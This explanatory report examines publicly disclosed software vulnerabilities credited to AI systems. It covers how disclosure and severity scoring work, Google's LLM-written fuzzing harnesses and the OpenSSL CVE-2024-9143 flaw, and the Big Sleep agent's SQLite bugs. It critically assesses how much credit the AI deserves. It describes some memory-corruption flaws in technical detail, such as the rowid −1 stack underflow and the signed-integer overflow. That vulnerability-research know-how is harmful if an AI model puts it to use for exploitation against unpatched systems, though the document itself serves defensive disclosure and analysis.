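# Real-World Software Vulnerabilities Found with AI: The Public Record and the Human Work Behind It

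## What counts as a vulnerability found with AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security rules, for example by reading private data or running unauthorized code. People have looked for such flaws for decades by reading code and using automated tools. Since 2024, companies and independent researchers have credited AI systems, mostly large language models, with finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An announcement in 2024 might concern a single bug, but by 2 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to its disclosure dashboard.

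"Found with AI" covers a wide range of cases. At one end, a person picks a program, suspects a particular function and asks a model to confirm the suspicion. At the other, a model searches hundreds of projects and people see only what it reports. To tell these cases apart, readers need some vocabulary and an understanding of what happens to a flaw between the first suspicion and the public advisory.

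### A small example

The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a bug with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

Many of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. For example, a photo viewer might set aside 16 bytes of memory for a picture's caption. Each photo file includes the length of its caption, and the viewer copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. A 40-byte caption overruns the space by 24 bytes and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. If that memory holds another caption, the user sees garbled text, but if it holds the address of the code the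 viewer will run next, an attacker may be able to take over the program with a carefully crafted file. One line of code that rejects captions longer than 16 bytes fixes the bug.

In a use-after-free, a related flaw, the viewer releases the caption's memory when the user closes the photo but keeps the old address, and later reads from that address after the memory has been reused. Logic flaws, such as a login page that skips the password check in one rare case, don't corrupt memory but can be just as serious.

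### Zero-days, CVEs and severity scores

"Zero-day" is the least consistently defined of the common terms. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), by Google's threat analysts, reserves it for flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed. It counts 90 of these for 2025, roughly 35% of them memory-safety bugs. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, describes three definitions of "zero-day vulnerability" in use in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*: a flaw unknown to both vendor and public, one that becomes public before the vendor knows of it, or one that becomes public before a fix exists.

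When a company announces that AI found a zero-day, it usually means only that the software's maintainers (the people responsible for the project) did not know about the flaw when the AI found it. The flaw may never have been used in an attack. Anthropic's thousands of reports are therefore not directly comparable with Google's 90, which counts flaws that attackers had used.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue, with an identifier such as CVE-2026-5194. The CVE Program authorises various organisations, often the software's own makers, to assign the numbers. The maker normally gets the first chance to assign one. If it declines to number a flaw that is already public, or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides.

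Each flaw that can be fixed separately gets its own CVE number. If ten photo viewers share the same faulty caption code, they share one CVE, but there should be ten if their programmers each made the same mistake independently. Research findings do not always match CVEs one to one. One Anthropic finding in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs, and many fixed bugs have none because some maintainers release the fix without publishing an advisory.

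Severity is usually given as a CVSS score from 0 to 10. Under the current versions, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The base score reflects properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the victim has to click on something. It leaves out how many people run the software and whether anyone is attacking it. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, stressed when describing CVSS version 4 that only the organisation using the software can supply that context. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A score of 10.0 can also reflect missing information. According to the same page, last updated in 2024, the database's staff assume the worst and give a flaw that score if the vendor publishes no details.

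### The life of a flaw

Take the caption bug again, and suppose nobody has noticed it yet.

Someone first has to choose the photo viewer as a target. Programs that open files from strangers are popular targets because an attacker controls the input. The next step is to search the program for vulnerabilities, and there are three established methods for doing this.

- Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It needs a harness, a small program that passes those inputs to a chosen part of the software. A fuzzer would probably hit the caption bug quickly, provided somebody had written a harness that reaches the caption code. It is poor at noticing a missing password check, because nothing crashes.
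- Static analysis examines code without running it, looking for suspicious patterns such as a copy with no length check. It covers a lot of code cheaply and tends to raise many false alarms.
- Manual code review means a person reading the code and reasoning about what it assumes. Reviewers can catch flaws in logic that no pattern describes, but they are slow and expensive.

A language model can read code somewhat as a reviewer does. An agent, which is a model that works in steps with tools, can also run the program, start a fuzzer or inspect a crash in a debugger.

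If the search turns up the missing length check, the finding is still only a candidate. Triage, the sorting of real flaws from duplicates and false alarms, might show that an earlier function already rejects long captions, which would make the candidate a false positive. If the candidate survives, the finder builds a proof of concept, here a photo with a 40-byte caption that crashes the viewer, and sends a private report to the maintainers. They reproduce the crash, judge its priority, and write and test a patch. After publication, every user still has to install the update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats this last step, deployment, as a separate phase.

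AI can contribute at any step in this chain. A model may only write the fuzzing harness, or it may pick the function, find the bug, build the proof, draft the report and propose the patch. In the triaged part of Anthropic's programme, the company's Claude models generate candidates, and outside security firms then reproduce each one, assess its severity and write the report. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

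Credit lines rarely show this division of labour. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists AI analysis, audits and fuzzing as ways the company finds flaws, and gives "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" as the credit. Aardvark is OpenAI's security agent, but its name on an advisory does not show how much of the work it did.

### Disclosure and its deadlines

Reporting a flaw privately and delaying its publication are parts of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating who receives it, and then telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. The period of secrecy between the private report and publication is called the embargo.

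Embargoes have deadlines because vendors were slow to fix flaws without them. For over a decade before joining Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took more than six months. Project Zero (2019), in a page updated in July 2025, reports that under a 90-day limit only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch.

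AI has led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero will publish vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets that once yielded a few a year, and it expects attackers to be finding them as well. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company will cut its window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is similar, that different models increasingly find the same bugs.

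The newest AI finds are always the hardest to assess, because outsiders can check very little during an embargo. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, but gives no technical description. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets readers confirm later that the details weren't altered, but they can't use it to judge the quality of the finding.

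### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The photo that triggers the crash proves that the caption bug exists. An exploit would have to do more, such as control the overrun precisely enough to run the attacker's code and then get past modern systems' defences. Attackers often need to chain several flaws together. Project Zero long defended publishing its reports on the grounds that a typical report described one link in the chain, and that turning it into a practical attack took substantial further work.

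That defence has weakened. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers using language models can have a working exploit as soon as a patch is released. Even so, finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate achievements, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. For example, an AI system that reports a memory overrun has not shown remote code execution, the ability to run one's own code on another machine over a network.

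### Six questions

Announcements of vulnerabilities found with AI tend to start with the flaw and give few details about the work around it. Readers can identify that work by asking six questions.

1. Who chose the target? An expert who points a model at a neglected file parser with a history of bugs has already narrowed the search a great deal. Selection can also happen afterwards, when a team tries many programs and writes about the few where something turned up.

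2. What hint did the AI have? It may have started from the whole codebase or from a single function. In variant analysis it starts from a known or fixed bug and looks for similar ones, which is a much easier task than starting cold.

3. How many runs and candidates lay behind the reported find? Language models give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model spots the caption bug in one run out of 50 and raises four false alarms in every run. The announcement has one real bug in it, and somebody had to deal with 200 false ones. Anthropic, unusually, publishes its starting figure: 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026, a count that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis before triage.

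4. Who separated true from false? Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of those candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The rate is impressive, but the programme gives priority to findings that look serious, so it may not hold for the unreviewed remainder. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without that independent check, some because the maintainers asked for them. In those cases much of the sorting fell to the recipients.

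5. Who proved the impact and wrote the report? A maintainer can act on a clear report with a working test file in an afternoon, whereas a vague one may cost days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding, and that the company labels AI finds as such and attaches a candidate patch where it can. Others send whatever the model wrote.

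6. How serious, reachable and new was the flaw? These are separate matters. A dangerous-looking overrun may sit in code that no attacker can get to. Severity depends on who is judging, and Anthropic's ledger has room for three ratings, from Claude, from the outside firm and from the maintainer. The security company VulnCheck complained in 2026 that the ledger gave no underlying metrics for any of them, which made it impossible to see why Claude's ratings ran high. Novelty can fail as well. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered several of its own totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others it had already made.

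### Borderline cases

Some discoveries are hard to classify under these definitions. Developers may fix a bug before releasing the affected code, as they did with the flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in the SQLite database in 2024. The flaw was real and the maintainers had not known of it, but no user of an official release was exposed. Under the CVE rules, flaws in products that were never publicly available should not receive CVE numbers, but it is unclear whether unreleased code in a public repository counts as publicly available.

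A vulnerability may also be only partly new. Someone may have suspected it years earlier without proving it, as with a PHP flaw suspected in 2024, two years before an AI find made it news. In such a case, the AI may deserve credit more for the proof than for the idea. When a repair is incomplete, the CVE rules let the numbering organisation decide whether the remaining weakness is a new vulnerability or part of the old one.

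Maintainers decline to fix some real bugs because the faulty code is rarely reachable or because the project never promised to resist that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these bugs as true positives, but a maintainer with many reports to review might well not.

The AI's contribution can be just as hard to determine. If a model writes a harness and an ordinary fuzzer then uses it to trigger a crash, the fuzzer literally found the bug, but it would never have reached that code without the harness.

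## Google's AI-written fuzzing harnesses and the OpenSSL bug, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Google began using language models to write fuzzing harnesses, while an ordinary fuzzer still did the searching. By November 2024 the company had credited this combination with finding 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Whether AI found the OpenSSL bug depends on how much credit writing the harness deserves.

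### Code that no harness reaches

A fuzzer can only test code that its harness calls. If the photo viewer's only harness passed files to the pixel decoder, the fuzzer would never find the caption bug, however long it ran. Developers track this problem by measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during fuzzing.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 as a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and reports the bugs it finds to their maintainers. By August 2023 it supported more than 1,000 projects, but according to Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), it covered only about 30% of an average project's code.

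More harnesses would have raised that figure, but people had to write them by hand. They had to know how a project expects other programs to call its functions, including what to set up beforehand and what to clean up afterwards. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, rarely have time to do this for a whole codebase. Google estimated that writing good harnesses for tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, would take a person at least a day, and that covering every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years.

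Google's first experiment used a language model to write fuzzing harnesses. None of the early harnesses compiled. After the team revised its prompts several times, coverage of tinyxml2 rose from 38% to 69% without anyone editing the model's code. One generated harness also rediscovered a 2022 OpenSSL flaw in code that no harness had covered before. Because that flaw was already public, the result showed that the method could find real bugs, but not yet that it could find new ones.

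### From first draft to crash report

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) breaks a developer's work on a harness into five steps and describes how much of each the model could do.

1. **Drafting.** The model receives the source code of one function, along with code that calls it, and writes a harness. Google later added type definitions and existing unit tests to the prompt, because the model tended to invent whatever details it lacked.
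2. **Repairing compile errors.** The framework tries to compile the draft and sends any errors back to the model. One draft referred to a data type that did not exist in the web library under test.
3. **Trial run.** A harness that crashes immediately is probably faulty itself. In one case a harness for the SQLite database tried to open data in a table that it had never created, and the model added the command to create it.
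4. **Longer run and triage.** A conventional fuzzer runs the harness for an extended period. The model then reads each crash report and decides whether the fault lies in the harness or in the project.
5. **Patching.** Someone fixes the flaw.

In August 2023 the model drafted the fuzzing harnesses and fixed compile errors. By November 2024 it could also do the trial run and sort the crashes, though Google did not yet trust its verdicts without human review. People still wrote the patches. Google expected its results to contain more real vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported.

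Google had good reason to triage crashes carefully. A crash is normally strong evidence of a bug because anyone can rerun the input that caused it, but a faulty harness can also crash a sound library by misusing it. When one harness crashed the compression library Snappy, the report appeared to show a use-after-free in Snappy's own code. The model correctly traced the fault to the harness, which had freed memory that Snappy still needed. A system that writes thousands of harnesses can produce many crashes like this.

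People also did little to steer the model towards particular bugs. The tool Fuzz Introspector picked out promising code with poor coverage, and the prompts contained instructions to write a working harness but no hint that anything was wrong with the function. Most of the human effort went into the pipeline, including a system that indexed code from projects across OSS-Fuzz so that prompts could include parts of it.

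### Coverage gains and 26 vulnerabilities

Google released the framework as open source in January 2024. Its announcement, *Scaling security with AI* (2024), reported the first two new vulnerabilities the framework had found, in the widely used libraries cJSON and libplist. The project's documentation, Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*, describes an early experiment on 297 projects in which the model produced useful harnesses for 160. Java was harder. The team's *Enhancing Java Fuzzing with LLMs* (2024) reports that, of 592 target functions, 280 got a harness that compiled and only 102 got one that explored any code.

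By November 2024, the number of C and C++ projects with better coverage had risen to 272, and the new harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines. Google's most dramatic figure, a 7,000% increase in one project, deserves less weight. The project is oneDNN, a neural-network library, where coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The documentation lists oneDNN's total size as 210 lines, which is too small because it counts only code that the old harnesses compiled. Google warns that new harnesses can bring in additional code and inflate the percentages.

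The 26 vulnerabilities were mostly memory-safety bugs. A later version of Google's list has 30 entries, of which 19 are out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the space it set aside. Only the OpenSSL entry has a CVE number. According to SC Media's *Google's AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities*, all 26 came from harnesses written by code-bison, an early Google coding model, although the framework also supported newer models such as Gemini and GPT-4o. Finding these bugs evidently did not require the best model available.

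A year and a half of work on AI harnesses had produced 26 finds, a small number for OSS-Fuzz. The service had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, or about 26 a week.

That comparison is a little harsh, because the affected projects had already gone through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, which had presumably found the easy bugs. Google says the existing harnesses could not have reached any of the new bugs. In cJSON, a person had already written a harness for the function that contained the bug. Running a line of code once does not test it under every setting or in every state, so a second harness that calls the same function differently can still find a bug.

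### An OpenSSL flaw from 2002

The OpenSSL bug, CVE-2024-9143, was in code for an unusual kind of elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve systems do arithmetic in a finite set of numbers called a field. This code uses binary fields, written GF(2^m), in which each "number" is a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. After multiplying two of these polynomials, the software divides the result by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder, much as hour 15 is 3 on a 12-hour clock.

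OpenSSL stores the fixed polynomial as a string of bits and converts it into a list of exponents. For example, x⁴ + x + 1 becomes 10011 and then the list 4, 1, 0. A valid polynomial for this purpose has a constant term, the final 1, so its list ends in 0. The code that calculates remainders relies on that 0, but the functions that prepared the list didn't check for it. If a program supplied x⁴ + x, the list would be 4, 1, and the calculation could run past the end of it, reading or overwriting other memory.

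*Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse* (Dukhovni, 2024) was a short patch that made the conversion function reject polynomials that have no constant term or are excessively large. Dukhovni wrote it within three days of Google's report on 16 September, and four other people reviewed it. He noted that someone had reported "a closely related issue" earlier, but did not explain how close it was. The weakness around the bug may therefore have been partly known, although the bug itself was new.

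Google estimated that the flaw had existed for two decades, and the code's history supports this. Möller (2002) added the binary-field code to OpenSSL on 2 August 2002, after Stebila and Chang (2002) submitted it as a contribution from Sun Microsystems.

The bug probably lasted so long because ordinary use never triggers it. Security certificates describe these curves in a standard format that cannot express a polynomial without a constant term. According to OpenSSL's advisory (2024), no protocol known to the developers would let a bad value through, and an application would need an "exotic" encoding to be at risk. The same restriction may explain why the older harnesses missed the bug, although Google has not given the reason. A harness that feeds certificates to OpenSSL can pass only well-formed polynomials to this code, whereas one that calls the low-level functions directly can pass any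 value. Few people seem to have cared about the code, either. OpenBSD developers wrote "It won't be missed" in the log message when they deleted it from their own version of the library in 2023.

### One flaw, four scores

OpenSSL rated the bug's severity "Low" and left the fix for the next regular update of each version instead of making a special release. In its announcement, Google emphasised the library's importance but did not mention the rating.

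The US cybersecurity agency CISA, not OpenSSL, added the often-quoted CVSS score of 4.3 (medium) to the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024). Other databases give different scores. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024) includes an earlier score of 3.7, and OSV's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024) listed the flaw at 8.8 in November 2026 without giving a reason. The Linux company SUSE scored it 7.0.

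| Source of the rating | Score | Assumed difficulty of an attack | Assumed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Low (no number) | Vulnerable applications unlikely to exist | Crash, with remote code execution hard to rule out |
| OpenCVE, October 2024 | 3.7 | High | Minor disruption |
| CISA, November 2024 | 4.3 | Low, for an attacker with basic access | Minor tampering, no disruption |
| SUSE, October 2024 | 7.0 | High | Serious disruption, minor leaks and tampering |
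| OSV, November 2026 | 8.8 | Low, for an attacker with basic access | Serious leaks, tampering and disruption |

Kunz (2024) asked OpenSSL and SUSE about the gap and posted their answers to the oss-security mailing list. OpenSSL considers how likely an attack is, and it thought this one extremely unlikely. SUSE had applied the standard CVSS formula, which gives likelihood little weight. OpenSSL's rating is more useful here because the danger depends almost entirely on whether any real application accepts these polynomials, and OpenSSL's developers knew of none that did. CISA's assessment also recorded no exploitation. The affected code is widespread, however, and Siemens's part of the catalogue entry, last updated in May 2026, lists several industrial controllers that contain it.

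### Did AI find the bug?

Google called the flaw one of the first in critical software "discovered by LLMs", which arguably overstates the model's role. The model wrote a small program that called some OpenSSL functions, and nothing in Google's account suggests that it identified the missing check. A conventional fuzzer produced the bad polynomial and hit the crash. People built the pipeline and reviewed its results, and Dukhovni explained the missing check in his patch and fixed it.

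Researchers were automating harness writing before they used language models for it. They published systems such as FUDGE in 2019 and FuzzGen in 2020. More recent papers, including *MASFuzzer* (2026) and *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), cite these systems as earlier work.

There is also a case for crediting the model with the discovery. OSS-Fuzz had the fuzzer and the computing power for years but lacked the harness, which the model wrote without being told where to look for a mistake. If a human engineer had written that harness, most people would credit the engineer, even though a fuzzer triggered the crash.

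That argument is enough to justify "found with AI", the phrase Google used for all 26 bugs. "Discovered by LLMs" goes too far, because it suggests that a model recognised the flaw, as Google's Big Sleep agent did with a SQLite bug at around the same time. OpenSSL's advisory credits the report to "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen", which is the whole pipeline, and that seems about right. Google did not report a test in which people or an older generator wrote new harnesses for the same functions, so it is uncertain how much the model mattered compared with simply having more harnesses. Google also did not say in its announcement how many crashes reviewers discarded to arrive at 26.

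### Harness generation in 2025 and 2026

Google's list of bugs grew only from 26 to 30 in the later version, but academic interest in the technique has continued. *MASFuzzer* appeared in April 2026 and *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* in July, and both cite Google's framework. In OpenSSL, attention has moved to other methods, including those of the startup AISLE, which later reported more flaws there.

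Google has since turned to patching, which it had not automated in 2024. An early experiment resolved 15% of the bugs it targeted. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would pass its crashes to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a fix. The service covers memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. It tests that each patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks nothing else, and it sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. During the beta, Google engineers also review the patches.

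Kilian and Ingram argue that fuzzing is still worthwhile now that AI agents can search code directly. Agents often raise false alarms, and running the best models continuously over a large codebase costs more than most projects can afford, whereas OSS-Fuzz is free to them and has a false-positive rate near zero. Google is promoting its own service, and the Snappy crash shows that the low false-positive rate depends on sound harnesses. Still, a crash that anyone can reproduce is easier to check than a model's written argument. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that, after a run of poor AI-generated submissions to its bug bounty for open-source software, Google had begun asking for stronger proof, such as a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz.

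## Google's Big Sleep agent and its SQLite bugs, 2024 to 2025

In early October 2024, a few weeks after Google reported the OpenSSL flaw, another group at the company used a language model to find a bug in SQLite, a database engine that developers build into many kinds of software. Big Sleep, an agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, read the code, wrote test queries and ran them until the program crashed, without using a fuzzer. In July 2025 Google credited Big Sleep with finding a second SQLite flaw, which the company said attackers were about to use, and in August it announced that the agent had found 20 flaws in other programs. Google published a detailed account of the first bug and much less about the rest.

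### Naptime, the agent's predecessor

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Project Zero started in mid-2023. The name Naptime is a joke that researchers might nap while the software did their job. Naptime gives a language model four tools based on the way human researchers work (Glazunov and Brand, June 2024).

- The code browser shows the source of any function and finds the places that refer to it.
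- A Python environment does exact calculations and builds complicated test inputs.
- The debugger runs the program on those inputs and can pause it to inspect values.
- The reporter lets the agent submit a result or give up. When it submits one, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed.

The controller's check filters out a common kind of false positive, the convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist. It also makes Naptime, like a fuzzer, better suited to memory-safety bugs than to logic flaws. The system makes several independent attempts at each problem because the team found that models explored different hypotheses inefficiently in a single run.

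Project Zero tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small programs with planted bugs. Meta's researchers had shown each model a whole program and asked for an input that would trigger the bug, with no chance to reason or experiment. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tasks. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in 20. With Meta's original prompt, it reached only 0.20 in 20 attempts, so most of the gain came from the tools and the chance to reason. On harder memory-corruption tasks, the model scored 0.76 in 20 attempts, but this fell to 0.55 after the team removed an accidental shortcut that made some programs easy to crash.

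Glazunov and Brand did not think such tools were ready to make much difference to researchers' daily work. Every benchmark program contains a bug and takes input the same way. In a real codebase, a researcher has to work out where to look and what an attacker could control, which is a large part of the job.

### Starting from recent changes

The Big Sleep team made the agent's job easier by assigning it a form of variant analysis, which gave it a place to start. Google Project Zero chose this task because attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, which suggested that fuzzing was not catching them. The team also thought that current models would do better with a concrete theory to test than with an open-ended search.

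The Big Sleep team picked SQLite to see whether it could find a more serious bug than the one Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found there earlier in the year. Team members collected recent commits (recorded changes to the code) and removed by hand those that were trivial or only affected documentation. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developer's message and the diff (the lines changed) and asked it to search the current version of SQLite for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

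That is a weaker hint than "variant analysis" usually implies. A recent commit is not necessarily a security fix, so the agent did not always have a known vulnerability to work from. In the run that Google published, the commit was a large change to how SQLite handles certain search conditions, and the bug the agent found was only loosely related to it. The commit did point to the right area of the code, since it concerned conditions on virtual tables and the bug was in the code for one of them.

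### A row identifier of −1

SQLite computes the rows of a virtual table on request instead of storing them. The bug was in generate_series, a virtual table that produces a sequence of numbers. A query can specify a range, such as 1 to 10, and add conditions that the rows must meet.

SQLite's description of each condition includes the number of the column it applies to. SQLite numbers ordinary columns from 0. Each row also has an identifier, the rowid, which isn't an ordinary column, so SQLite gives it the number −1. This is a sentinel value, a number with a special meaning in a field that normally holds something else, and any code that reads the field has to handle it separately.

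The function seriesBestIndex did not handle conditions on the rowid correctly. It recorded which conditions applied to the start, stop and step of the sequence, which are columns 1, 2 and 3. To do this, it subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result, 0, 1 or 2, as a position in a short array. For the rowid, which SQLite numbers as column −1, the result was −2. C, the language SQLite is written in, does not prevent a write to position −2 of an array, so the function wrote to memory two places before the array began.

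The array was on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their temporary variables, so Google called the flaw a stack buffer underflow. When the team tested a release build, the stray write damaged the address that the function used to find the next condition, and the function followed the damaged address on its next pass through the loop. The team judged this "likely exploitable", although the details depended on the compiler and its settings. The team's account did not include a working exploit.

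### The published run

Google published excerpts from one successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent first read the diff and suggested that SQLite might mishandle search conditions in two query-planning functions. It then explored the code in several steps that Google left out of its account, adapted a test case from the commit, and ran it.

The test relied on an extension that was missing from the team's build of SQLite, so the program exited with an error before reaching the suspected code. The agent worked out from the error message that it needed a different virtual table, searched the source for built-in ones and chose generate_series. In some other runs the model went straight to generate_series, apparently from prior knowledge of SQLite, which the researchers said seemed better than their own.

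With the new table, the agent's query passed the planning function the agent had been investigating and reached seriesBestIndex, where the program crashed. Until then, the agent had been looking for "incorrect constraint handling" without specifying what was incorrect. Google compared the run to a human investigation that starts with one idea and ends by reproducing a slightly different bug.

The agent explained the flaw clearly only after the crash. It traced the failure to the column number, recognised that a condition on the rowid would produce −1, and wrote a one-line query to trigger that case. It also calculated the resulting −2. The explanation listed the stop and step columns in the wrong order, but this did not affect the result. The team considered the final summary almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

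The crash message had helped a good deal. Google had given the agent a debug build, which includes assertions, the programmers' checks for conditions that should always be true. SQLite's developers had already written one that required the position in the array to be between 0 and 2. When the agent found a query that broke this rule, the program stopped and printed the name of the function and the failed condition. A release build leaves out the assertion and carries on to the bad write. The evidence that this write could be dangerous came from the team's own tests, not from the published part of the run.

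Google did not report how many commits it tried, how many runs it made or how many wrong leads the agent followed, so the success rate is unknown. It described the work as its first extensive experiment of this kind on real software.

SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it had appeared in an official release. Even if it had been released, few applications would have been exposed, because an application that uses only the core SQLite library would not normally contain generate_series. SQLite's documentation describes it as an optional extension that comes with the command-line program. The developers' list of CVEs has no entry for the bug, although it includes a 2019 CVE for a different bug that was only ever in a development version.

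Google carefully described the find as the first public example of an AI agent discovering an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported Google's clarification that other AI tools had already found different types of vulnerability. Google had also reported the OpenSSL flaw, another memory-safety bug, before the SQLite bug, but a fuzzer rather than an AI agent had found it.

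### Why fuzzers had missed it

The query that triggered the bug was so short that the team wondered why years of fuzzing had not produced it. As with OpenSSL, part of the reason was that the fuzzers were not testing the vulnerable code. The OSS-Fuzz harness for SQLite did not include generate_series, and another harness contained an older version of seriesBestIndex, without the bug. A third setup tested the same command-line program the agent had used, but few people seemed to run it.

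The team then tried to find the bug with that third setup, using a popular fuzzer called AFL. They checked that the fuzzer's starting examples contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid", then ran it for 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. AFL did not find the bug. Adding the keywords to its dictionary, the list of words it can insert into inputs, did not solve the problem either. AFL seemed likely to find the bug quickly only if a starting example was already very close to the query that caused the crash.

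AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and changes them further. That works poorly here because the faulty line also runs in harmless queries. A query with a condition on the start column reaches the line without any problem, and the coverage figures don't guide the fuzzer toward replacing that column with the rowid. A reader who knows that −1 is a special value can see the problem at once.

The experiment is some evidence that the agent could find bugs that a general-purpose fuzzer would struggle to find, but the comparison was uneven. AFL is a poor match for SQL, the text language of database queries, because most of its random changes produce queries that SQLite rejects as invalid. A fuzzer built to generate valid queries would have done better. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities, and it called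 its own results highly experimental. It also did not say how much computing time the agent used, so readers cannot compare the two methods on that measure.

### CVE-2025-6965, a flaw attackers reportedly knew about

On 15 July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2025), announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had discovered a critical SQLite vulnerability "known only to threat actors". Walker said Google had predicted that these actors were about to use it and had stopped them. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

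The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, again made SQLite use a negative number as a position in an array. It affects aggregate queries, which combine many rows into a result such as a total. SQLite keeps an array of the columns that such a query refers to, and the faulty code stored a position in that array as a signed 16-bit integer. This format can't hold a number above 32,767, so 32,768 becomes −32,768, and SQLite then reads and writes memory well outside the array.

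Google published a technical advisory on the bug, which Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, relayed to the oss-security mailing list in September. The advisory explains how the number becomes negative and where the program then misuses it. SQLite's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it in version 3.50.2, released on 28 June 2025. The two accounts date the fix three days apart, too large a gap for time zones to explain. The developers recorded it on 27 June, but according to Google's advisory, the company reported the flaw on 28 June and the developers fixed it on 30 June.

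Google provided much less evidence about the attackers. A spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that Google's threat intelligence staff, who track hacking groups, had found traces of preparations to use a zero-day but "could not immediately identify the vulnerability". They passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the bug. Google would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what the indicators were.

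Google may have had good reason to protect its sources, but the claim that attackers knew of the flaw and planned to use it rests entirely on Google's word. Official records neither confirm the claim nor rule it out. When the CVE entry appeared on 15 July, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) recorded its exploitation status as "none", which would be expected whether Google had stopped the attack in time or nobody had been planning one. By April 2026 the US agency CISA had changed the status to "poc", for proof of concept, which does not indicate a real attack.

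How much Big Sleep contributed is also uncertain. Walker wrote that the agent "discovered" the vulnerability, but the official entry, which Google supplied, credits "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep" (reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)*, 2025).

In 2025 the agent, or the people using it, also had an unusually good hint. Google's staff had reason to believe that a particular unknown flaw existed in SQLite, whereas in 2024 they had started from the assumption that it might contain another bug. This made it worthwhile to keep searching long after an ordinary search would have stopped. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, argued in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that a person doing the agent's job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to spot the flaw.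 Joyce did not say how the agent had worked, but the remark suggests that the staff may have known even more, and that the search may have come down to comparing those versions. If so, the task was much narrower than searching all of SQLite. Outsiders can't check, because Google did not publish this run, although it had published the one in 2024.

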